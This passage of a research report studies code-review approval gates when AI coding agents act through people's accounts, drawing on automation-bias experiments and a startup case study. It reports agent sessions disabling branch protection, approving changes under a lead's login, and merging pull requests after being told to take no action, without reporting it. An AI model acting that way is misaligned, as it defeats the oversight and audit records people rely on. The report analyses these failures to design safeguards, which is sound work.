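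Most gates also accept any two members of a team, which gives the attacker more combinations to try. In a team of ten, with p = 1% for each member, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of controlling at least one account and a 0.43% chance of controlling at least two. The two-person rule therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 22, which is still large but well short of 100.

An attacker who controls the author's account may not need the second account, because he can submit a harmful change and hope that an honest colleague approves it. If she approves such changes 30% of the time, the total probability for two particular accounts is p × (p + (1 − p) × 0.3), or about 0.31%. Nearly all of that comes from the honest colleague's approvals. The rule therefore cuts the risk to about a third, rather than the hundredth implied by p², and any further reduction depends on how carefully she reviews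 changes.

### Experiments with crews, nurses and radiologists

Aviation, hospitals and cancer screening relied on second people long before code review did, and researchers have tested whether they help.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had students do simulated flight tasks alone or in two-person crews, with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid didn't report, and as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow contradicted advice, but no less likely to miss unreported problems. Students aren't professional pilots, but their situation resembles an approval gate where two reviewers read the same agent's report and it lists no problems.

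Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Double Checking the Administration of Medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reviewed 16 articles and found too little evidence to support or reject the practice. In the one randomised trial, the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so the second nurse reduced errors, but about seven in ten still occurred. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and also found insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

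Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) offer a likely reason in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*. They watched nurses in a children's hospital and found that only about 1% of the required double checks were independent. In over 90%, one nurse had told the other what to expect, for instance by reading out the dose she had calculated. These primed checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors. An approver who starts with the author's explanation, or with a review agent's verdict, is also making a primed check.

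Results are better in mammogram screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read each image and settle disagreements through a further reader or a discussion. *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled studies that compared this with a single reader. Double reading with arbitration raised the odds of finding a cancer by between 2% and 15%, and lowered the odds of calling a woman back for more tests by between 4% and 8%. The second reader helped find more cancers without adding false alarms, but the gain was modest for twice the reading.

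The second reader needn't always be a person. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, software sorted the mammograms by risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists instead of one. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that screening this way found 29% more cancers than standard double reading, with 44% less reading. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the difference came from that help and how much from changing the number of readers. The result is still good evidence that two people don't always find more than one person with a good tool.

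When two radiologists read the same images, both answer the same narrow question about every image, they can do so without seeing each other's answers, and later tests often show who was right. Few code reviewers work under these conditions, but a team could copy some of them by having each reviewer write down her findings before she opens anyone else's comments.

### One person in charge of a release

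In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression package found on most Linux systems. Anyone with a particular secret key could have run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

Somebody using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz since 2021. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Lasse Collin, the volunteer who ran the project, to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and eventually published releases without needing anyone else's approval.

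Jia Tan hid the harmful code in binary files that looked like test data and added them to the public repository. The instructions that unpacked the code during the build were only in the release archives, which Jia Tan uploaded separately. Several Linux distributions used these archives in testing or development versions before Freund reported the attack.

Requiring a second reviewer on each pull request might not have stopped this. Odd-looking binary files are normal test data for a compression program, and the instructions that activated them were never in the repository. The two-person rule would also have needed to cover the release, with a second person building the archive from the public revision and comparing it with Jia Tan's upload. The comparison would have been tedious, because such archives normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, but it might have exposed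 the extra instructions.

The second person would also have had to be outside the operation, because an attacker with several invented identities could try to fill both positions. It took Jia Tan years to win one maintainer's trust, and having to win it twice would have made the attack slower and easier to notice.

### Collusion, and reliance on each other

Two people who conspire can defeat the rule, but an organisation can make this harder. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that conspirators can't count on being paired. In a team of ten, an author who chooses her own approver can always choose her one accomplice. If the team picks the approver at random, she gets the accomplice one time in nine and otherwise has to show the change to an honest colleague, which may deter her from trying. Afterwards, the record names two people who can explain what happened,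 provided each used her own account.

Agents can fail together without colluding. A hidden instruction in a file that both the writing agent and the review agent read could redirect both of them, especially if they are copies of one model. Choosing the reviewer at random from ten copies of that model would not prevent this.

Honest people can weaken the rule too, by relying on each other. The author takes less care because someone else will check, and the approver assumes the author has tested everything. Suppose this raises each one's miss rate from 30% to 42%. With r = 0.5, the two together miss just under 30% of faults, about as many as one careful reviewer would miss alone.

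Giving them different jobs makes this less likely. For the change to the evaluation script, one colleague could read the diff while another scores 50 raw answers by hand and compares her total with the script's. She would have the same role as Clark and Wilson's clerk at the loading bay, and could catch that the script discards answers beginning with a space even if everyone who read the code missed the fault.

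## When agents act through people's accounts

Code platforms enforce separation of duties by comparing accounts, so an agent that uses a colleague's login can pass for a second person. Manji measured how often this happened in all 786 pull requests that the startup Bashi AI merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026.

### Three engineers and their agents

Bashi AI builds software that analyses borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents, so the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In this audit, an outside auditor assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One criterion, CC8.1, expects the company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes. It doesn't require review by a second person, but Bashi AI chose to offer approval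 by someone other than the change's author as evidence that it meets the criterion.

The engineering team had a technical lead, Manji, and two software engineers. All their agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. Manji ran many sessions in parallel, each starting from a written brief. Some built features, one organised the work and merged finished pull requests, and one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. All of these sessions used Manji's GitHub login, the "lead account", which could also change the branch protection settings. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own account.

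Of the 786 pull requests, 229 carried an explicit sign of agent work, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Another 428 came from the lead account without such a sign. Manji counts these as agent work too, because he could check 342 of them against saved session transcripts and found that a session had opened 330 of those. In total, 657 pull requests (83.6%) were associated with agents. Of the rest, 63 came from a bot that updates outside packages, and the results below exclude those 63.

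### The core gate property

Manji checked GitHub's records for each merge instead of assuming that branch protection had worked. He used a five-step test for what he calls the core gate property: before the merge, someone other than the author had approved the exact revision that was merged, and the required check had passed on that same revision.

1. Take the last revision on the pull request's branch. The merge itself creates a new commit on the main branch, but nobody reviewed that one, so it doesn't count.
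2. Look for an approval of this revision from an account other than the author's, submitted before the merge. It must be that reviewer's latest review, and nobody may have dismissed it.
3. Collect every run of the required check on this revision that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails the test.
4. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded, and it must have finished before the merge.
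5. The merge has the property only if it meets the conditions in steps 2 and 4.

Suppose a colleague approves the fix to the evaluation script at 10:00, the check starts at 10:05, someone merges the fix at 10:06, and the check passes at 10:15. The merge lacks the property because the check was still running at 10:06, even though the fix had been approved and later passed its tests.

The test is stricter than branch protection in one respect. Under the core gate property, a required check must succeed, while GitHub also accepts one that ended as "skipped" or "neutral". No required check at Bashi AI had either result. The test took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run it on a schedule.

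### Results by period

Bashi AI tightened its rules in stages. During the setup period, administrators could merge without an approval. During the transition, the team had a rule requiring approval but switched off enforcement for some merges. From 3 October, enforcement stayed on.

| Period | Merges | Approval on the merged revision | Check passed first | Core gate property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
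| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

In the setup period, the missing part was nearly always the approval. For 264 merges, no other account had given approval beforehand, and for 22 more, the approval was for an earlier revision. In the transition period, 18 merges lacked the property. Reviewers approved 14 of them afterwards and never approved the other 4. From 3 October, every merge into the main branch had the property.

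In the last two periods, branch protection dismissed 106 approvals on a quarter of the pull requests because the revision had changed. Somebody had added new commits in 26 cases and rewritten the branch's history in 51. In the other 29, the new revision only brought in the latest main code. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". Tying approval to a revision therefore catches the edits that matter, but it also produces some approvals with almost no examination.

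### 71 approvals with an unknown decider

Of the 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October, 192 had approval from an engineer's account. The other 71 (27%) had approval only from the lead account.

Manji searched the transcripts of his sessions for the commands that submitted these approvals. Across the transition and enforced periods, the lead account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted the approval every time. Most went through a script that first confirmed that all checks had passed on the latest revision. Manji checked 15 of the matches by hand and found them all correct.

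The number of those 71 changes that no person accepted could be anything from 0 to 71, and nobody can now find out which. Sometimes Manji had made the decision and a session passed it on, and at other times he left the decision to a session that he had told to look for faults. Neither he nor GitHub recorded which was which. The transcripts show that a session issued a command, but not whether Manji had read the change.

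For an audit, this uncertainty is a defect even if Manji made every decision himself. The company offers the approval as evidence that a second person accepted the change, and these approvals can't establish that. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also bore signs of agent work on the engineer's side. An agent had worked on the code and an agent had submitted the approval, both running in Claude Code, while the record shows an engineer and a technical lead.

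The 192 merges approved from the engineers' accounts aren't a reliable comparison group of human decisions, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines and couldn't tell whether agents had submitted those approvals too.

He expects a SOC 2 auditor to test the changes that reached the live product and to read each approval as his own. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached it. He proposes to disclose the practice in the system description the company gives the auditor, and to back each approval with a record that a person with authority was responsible for the decision. No auditor has yet said whether that would be enough.

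### What public repositories can show

The same problem turns up in research. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote all the Lean code formalizing a long mathematical proof. Agent sessions generated the code in all 2,778 commits, but 2,314 (83.3%) were recorded under human accounts, and only 788 (28.4%) show any sign of an agent, either in the account name or in a co-author line. A reader who relied on the commit history would therefore credit people with most of the work.

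This happens because an agent often commits through the developer's own command line and may not identify itself, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains. Detectors can't fully recover the missing attribution later. *Agent or Human?* (2026) concludes that a detector's score can help a team decide which commits to review first, but that only disclosure identifies the ones an agent wrote. It advises researchers to read a "human" label as meaning only that no recognised evidence of an agent was found.

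That advice matters for the largest study of who starts and who approves agents' changes. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) classified 29,585 public pull requests from five families of coding tools, more than 90% of them opened between April and September 2025. The study treated the account behind the first commit as the initiator and the account that merged the pull request as the approver. It counted an account as an agent if GitHub listed it as a bot or if its name contained a word such as "copilot", "devin" or "claude", and counted all other accounts as human.

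Agents initiated at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot, while people initiated at least 95.6% of those made with Claude Code and OpenAI's tools. People appeared to keep control of the merge with all of these tools, since an agent or other automation performed only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total.

Chung and Hassan traced each of the 54 merges. In 33, a person had completed a review before a bot carried out the merge, so a person had probably made the decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person might have set them to merge automatically once the checks passed, or an agent might have acted alone. Chung and Hassan note that the logs show who executed a merge but not who decided on it, and they treat these 21 (0.07% of all the pull requests) as an upper limit on the merges that agents made on their own authority.

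That limit holds only if people were operating the accounts labelled human. At Bashi AI, the lead account performed 317 of the 332 merges in the transition and enforced periods, and Manji traced 310 of those to commands, scripts or automatic-merge settings that came from agent sessions. Chung and Hassan's method would count all 317 as human-approved unless the account's login contained one of the listed words. Nobody knows how common Bashi AI's arrangement was in public projects in 2025, when agents were less capable. But the data can't show that people kept control of merging, because they don't distinguish a person from an agent using that person's account.

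The split between the two groups of tools has a similar weakness. Chung and Hassan take it to mean that people direct the work with some tools and agents lead it with others. They compared tools within 34 repositories that used both kinds, and the gap in initiation stayed at 96.8 percentage points, so differences between projects don't explain it, but differences in labelling might. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) read the published documentation of four coding tools. Copilot and Devin commit under the agent's name. Claude Code names the agent in a co-author line, which a user can switch off, and posts its replies to reviewers from the person's account. If a developer gives the same instruction to Copilot and to Claude Code, the first pull request may well count as agent-initiated and the second as human-initiated.

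### Other ways past the gate

Manji found four further weaknesses at Bashi AI. He points out that people with shared passwords and careless scripts have caused all of them before. Agents ran into them more often and much faster.

The credentials that let an agent session approve a change also let it turn the approval gate off, so the gate constrains the agent only while the agent leaves it on. Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. During an emergency security repair, a script lifted enforcement before each merge and restored it right after. Some of these changes were part of a recorded emergency procedure, which auditors treat differently from a plain breach.

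In another failure, someone re-ran a failed job, and the merge script then read a general summary of the pull request's checks instead of the result of the required one. It recorded four changes as passing and merged them. Three had failed the required check, and the check had not started on the fourth. Enforcement was off at the time, so nothing else blocked the merges. The script now reads the required check by name, on the exact revision.

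The gate also covered only the main and release branches. On 14 October, a session had eight pull requests to combine, each built on the one before. It merged seven of them into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the revision of the next pull request, so six were merged on approvals for an older revision, before checks on the new one had begun. This broke no rule, and the combined change later passed the full gate before entering the main branch. But an auditor reading the history would see seven merges by the technical lead, six of them on outdated approvals.

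Lastly, the gate did not enforce conditions that reviewers attached to their approvals. Just after the study period, one engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both as full approvals, and the lead account merged the changes without the fix. A reviewer who wants something done before the merge has to request changes and withhold approval until it is done.

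Written instructions did little to restrain the agents. In August, a session merged two pull requests even though Manji had told it to do research and take no action. He learned of the merges from a routine query, not from the session's report. Between 21 September and 8 October, he or his sessions wrote 45 standing corrections for later sessions to read. Only 3 were backed by a technical mechanism, and 7 by a partial one. The other 35 existed only as text, which a session would follow only if somebody gave it the file.

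### What the engineers said they checked

Records can't show how closely anyone read a change, so Manji asked his two engineers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests. One gave 3 and the other 4. They were less sure whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request that came from a colleague's account, and gave 2 and 3.

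The first engineer also used review agents, which read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then read the findings and the draft and decided whether to post it. Agents therefore contributed to some of the engineers' approvals too, but unlike with the lead account's approvals, a person says they checked the findings and made the decision. Manji acknowledges that this check is limited, because someone who goes through an agent's findings may never notice what the agent missed.

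Both engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran a new test that had passed the automated check and saw it fail three times out of five, and the author fixed it before the merge. The other mentioned trying boundary values. Both thought review added little when they only read the diff or confirmed what the checks had shown. Two people's opinions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Clark and Wilson's example of the clerk at the loading bay.

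Their answers also deserve somewhat less weight because Manji manages them and they could hardly be anonymous in a team of three. He lists other limits. The study covers one company and one repository, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. He directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. For the history of the protection settings, he relied on transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write. That log had recorded the four false passes as genuine. The counts of approvals and checks are more reliable because they come from GitHub's records, and he had little reason to inflate the finding about the 71 merges because it reflects badly on his own practice. It is unknown how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

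### Identities, lists and settings

Manji proposes a set of remedies, most of which Bashi AI had not tried when he wrote.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents their own GitHub identities | GitHub records an agent's action as a person's | Untested |
| Count approvals only from listed people | An agent's approval meets the requirement | Untested |
| Let only people change branch protection | An agent suspends the gate it works under | Untested |
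| Require someone else to approve the last push | Whoever edited the change last also approves it | Untested |
| Apply the rules to working branches too | Merges go in on outdated approvals | Untested |
| Make merge scripts read the required check by name | A script records a failed check as a pass | In use |
| Recompute the core gate property regularly | Merges slip past branch protection unnoticed | Done once, for the study |

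Most of the other safeguards depend on agents having separate identities. On GitHub, a team can register an agent as a GitHub App, an account type for software with its own name and permissions. Arlyn Labs' *Setup Github Agent Config* (2026) describes a setup where the agent can open and comment on pull requests, but every merge needs human approval. GitHub's audit log can also mark an event as an agent's, according to Farrag and Saber. For a review, though, the log records that someone submitted it but not whether it was an approval.

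Giving an agent its own identity doesn't stop its approval from counting. Manji notes that on GitHub the permission to open pull requests includes the permission to review them, and GitHub now lets administrators count approvals from its own review agent. The team has to restrict whose approval the gate accepts, for example with a code-owners file, which lists who must approve changes to which files. If the file names only people and branch protection requires a code owner's approval, agents can still comment and approve, but a person must also approve before the merge. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, recommends a similar rule that requires approval from a team with only human members. A list of approvers alone would not have blocked the 71 merges, because the lead account would have been on it.

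The agents must therefore lose access to people's logins as well. This is difficult when an agent runs on a developer's laptop, where it can reach the developer's saved login. *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch*, from ZenBusiness, describes an agent that handles package updates without ever holding a token. The agent can only request actions on a fixed list, and a server adds the token after the request has left the agent's isolated environment. An agent set up this way can't change branch protection unless somebody adds that action to the list. ZenBusiness' list includes approving and merging, so the method restricts the agent's actions but doesn't require a person to decide what gets merged.

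Giving agents separate identities also removes a check that the shared account provided by accident. Manji's sessions used his own account to open 185 of the pull requests merged into the main branch after 3 October. GitHub treated him as their author, so he couldn't approve them and an engineer had to. If the agents had opened them under their own identities, GitHub would have counted his approval as a review by someone other than the author. He could then have asked an agent for a change, approved it and merged it without anyone else in the company seeing it.

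GitHub has closed this gap for its own coding agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person's approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it. GitHub has also specified that this rule applies to whoever asked Copilot for the change. In July 2025, GitHub did not let the requester approve at all. Farrag and Saber quote GitHub's reason, which is to preserve the controls that teams expect from required approvals. The rule works because GitHub knows who gave Copilot the task. With another company's agent, a team may have to record the requester itself, or require two human approvals, as SLSA's highest level does when an agent opens the pull request under its own account.

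It is unclear how many of the 71 approvals the last-push rule would have rejected. In some cases, the lead account both approved the pull request and made the last push, but that push only brought the branch up to date. Manji doesn't know whether GitHub would count such an update as a push that needs review.

Some projects deliberately let an agent make late edits. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes a tool that takes over pull requests to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, once a person has approved them. If a check fails, the tool asks Claude for a repair and adds it as a new commit. It trusts the latest commit if a person approved it or the tool made it. The stated purpose of this rule is security, since the model works only on code that a person has read, and an outside contributor can't add hostile instructions after the approval. But the final revision can contain a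 repair that nobody has approved, and merging it would then fail Manji's test.

The agents' own software can also refuse some actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews what the agent is about to do. Farrag and Saber report that, by default, this mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, or disabling checks, until a person retries the action by hand. They found no documented block on merging outside that mode. Even auto mode might not have helped with the 71 merges, because the session was approving the engineers' pull requests, not its own, and a later session would have found an approval under the technical lead's name.

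Three days after the study ended, agents at Bashi AI were still using the lead account, and the last-push rule was still off. Before the auditor tests the company's controls, Manji plans to give the agents their own identity and allow only people to give approvals.

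## Experiments on accepting wrong machine advice, and what reduces it

An approver who signs with her own account can still let a machine decide for her. Automation bias includes two kinds of error she could make this way. Suppose a review agent has commented on the corrected evaluation script before she opens the pull request. If one comment wrongly states that the script handles every answer format, and she approves the change because of it, she makes what psychologists call an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice. If the comments don't mention answer formats, and she fails to notice that the script discards answers beginning with a space, she makes an error of omission, which means missing a fault that the machine didn't flag.

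Review agents list the problems they find and don't mention the rest of the change, so their failures mostly lead to errors of omission, in which the human reviewer misses a problem the agent didn't flag. Unfortunately, most of the remedies researchers have tested address errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice.

### Students in a flight simulator

The two errors first attracted attention in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing simulated flight tasks with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

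Eighty students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

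The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although a glance at the instruments would have shown the mistake.

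Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses than students without it, 88.67 against 83.68. They gave about 11 more on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The published abstract's claim that people without the aid did better is true of those 12 events, but not of all 100. A team that judged the aid by its total would keep it, and would be right if every event mattered equally, but in code review the few faults that an agent misses may include the most damaging ones.

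The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Doubting the aid was therefore not enough to make them check it. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Code review differs from this task in ways that could make people either less or more likely to accept wrong advice. The students had to attend to the joystick constantly, and a gauge left the red zone after ten seconds, whereas a reviewer can take as long as her workload allows. But the students could check the aid at a glance, while a reviewer may have to read hundreds of lines or write a test. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check.

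In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found both errors in novices and experts. They attributed the errors to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks attend to the ones that no machine is doing. This is usually sensible because the machine is usually right, and it seems more sensible with each hour that passes without a problem. Expertise helps people recognise a fault only if they look at it. For the same reason, Parasuraman and Manzey held that practice doesn't solve the problem.

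### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how much expertise helps people resist wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

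| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the loss in accuracy from about 60 percentage points to 37, but even the most experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures describe how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs.

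The radiologists were in much the same position as an approver who sees only the diff that the review agent read. A programmer can do better by running the code.

### Physicians with language models

Later experiments used advice from language models, which give fluent arguments instead of ratings. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did so.

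Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their reasoning scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received only sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's average includes its three cases with sound advice, so if the errors did not affect scores on those cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

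The trial had no group without AI advice, which makes the gap hard to interpret. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation would still score lower than one who had received the right answer, so some of the 14 points may reflect missing help rather than misplaced trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds). Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline, so it does some harm beyond the lack of correct help.

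Of these settings, the diagnosis trial is the closest to judging a research paper, because the physicians read an argument in prose, compared it with the facts of the case, and worked under a time limit. But the patients were fictitious, and nobody was held responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

### Programmers who start from a machine's review

In a controlled experiment, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*) recorded 29 experienced programmers for more than 50 hours as they reviewed programs, with or without a language model's review to start from. Those given the model's review accepted most of the issues in it as valid and concentrated on the lines flagged in it. They reported more low-severity issues than programmers who started from scratch, but no more high-severity issues, and they saved no time.

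Errors of omission would likely produce this pattern. A stronger model would direct reviewers to better places, but would still give them no reason to look elsewhere.

Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), suggests why programmers may not notice that their review was shallow. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code herself has to understand it first, or the change won't work. A reviewer can approve an agent's change that has passed the automated checks while mistakenly believing she understands it. Spinellis adds that language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, so a reviewer gets fewer of the clues that a person's mistakes tend to leave. The essay offers no measurements of its own, but the point about clues would be fairly easy to test by asking reviewers to find the same fault in human-written and AI-generated code.

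### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer can miss a fault because she can't tell it from sound work, or because her suspicion doesn't seem strong enough to hold up the merge. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, measures these two causes separately. Sensitivity is how well she can tell faulty work from sound work, and the threshold is how suspicious she must be before she objects.

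Suppose each change gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, which we can write as a number. For sound changes, the impressions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For faulty changes, the mean is d′ and the standard deviation is the same. She objects when her impression exceeds a threshold k. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x, then

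share of faults missed = Φ(k − d′)

share of sound changes refused = 1 − Φ(k).

A reviewer with a higher threshold for refusing work makes fewer needless refusals but misses more faults. More time, better evidence or more knowledge of the code might make her more sensitive to faults, so that she misses fewer at the same threshold.

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. If a share p of changes are faulty, and a missed fault costs C times as much as a needless refusal, the total cost is lowest at

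k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p) / (p × C)].

The table shows the result for a reviewer with d′ = 2 who treats the two mistakes as equally costly (C = 1).

| Faulty changes in her queue | Best threshold | Faults missed | Sound changes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 46 | 2.9 | 82% | 0.2% |

The last row shows the queue left after automated checks catch 80 of every 100 faults, as in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs. Her ability is the same in every row, but she misses far more faults in the last one because most suspicious-looking changes in that queue are sound.

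Missing more faults when they are rare is therefore a mistake if a missed fault does much more harm than a delay, but otherwise it may be reasonable. To keep her threshold at 1 when one change in 46 is faulty, the reviewer would have to treat a missed fault as 45 times as bad as a needless refusal. A team that wants her to be that strict should tell her the ratio. Otherwise she has to guess it, and her colleagues complain more readily about delays than about faults nobody has found yet.

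A clean report from a competent review agent makes a fault less likely, so it is also a fair reason to raise the threshold. That can't explain what Skitka's students did, because their gauges were always right and they had nothing to weigh once they looked. In another experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced omissions to lapses in vigilance. They attributed commissions partly to a failure to take other information into account and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement. A lower threshold won't help a reviewer find faults in a file she never opens, because she has no evidence about it.

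### Rare targets in visual search

The best evidence on rare faults comes from visual search, where people look for a target among other items. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

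Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether sensitivity or the threshold for reporting a target was responsible for the effect. Targets appeared on about half the trials in one condition and on 1% to 30% in the other, usually between 2% and 5%. When targets were rare, the threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, which is a very large effect. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and the researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers.

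The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data.

The threshold rose further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct, so people learn to expect nothing. In some classification tasks without feedback, the threshold falls instead, and people start to count doubtful items as examples of the rare category. Code reviewers seldom learn soon whether an approval was right, so their thresholds may move less than those in the laboratory. They might also start to object to trivial flaws once serious ones become rare.

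A raised threshold may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of these misses to wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. If approvers also miss errors mainly because their attention wanders, shortening their queues will do more good than asking them to be more suspicious.

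The rates in these experiments are realistic for a gate with good automated checks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in breast screening, a little below the rate of one fault in 181 outputs that an approver sees when automated checks catch 95% of faults. But people can learn the shape of a weapon in a bag, whereas they may have to work out what a program does to see a fault in it. The experiments therefore indicate the direction of the effect in code review better than its size.

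### Warnings, training and accountability

The easiest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka's experiment with crews and individuals also tested several versions of this on its 144 students. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, another was told that they must, and the last was also taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

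Students who learned about the two errors followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those who were told only that they could check. Students ordered to check followed 3.31, but in Skitka's analysis the difference from 3.84 was not statistically significant. The "Verify" prompt had no effect. None of the measures reduced omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

A standing notice that AI output may contain mistakes resembles the "Verify" prompt, and there is little reason to expect it to work better. Teaching reviewers about automation bias looks worthwhile because it requires so little, but it doesn't prevent the error that review agents are most likely to cause. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much worse they would have done without the course.

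Evidence that accountability reduces these errors is mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, students made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) made professional pilots accountable in simulated flights, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply be more careful in general.

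Putting a reviewer's name on an approval could therefore help if she expects to answer for whether the approval was correct. If her manager mostly asks why the queue is so long, she is accountable for speed instead. Accountability could also lead her to reject sound work more often, since nobody will blame her for a fault in a change she rejected.

### Judging before seeing the advice

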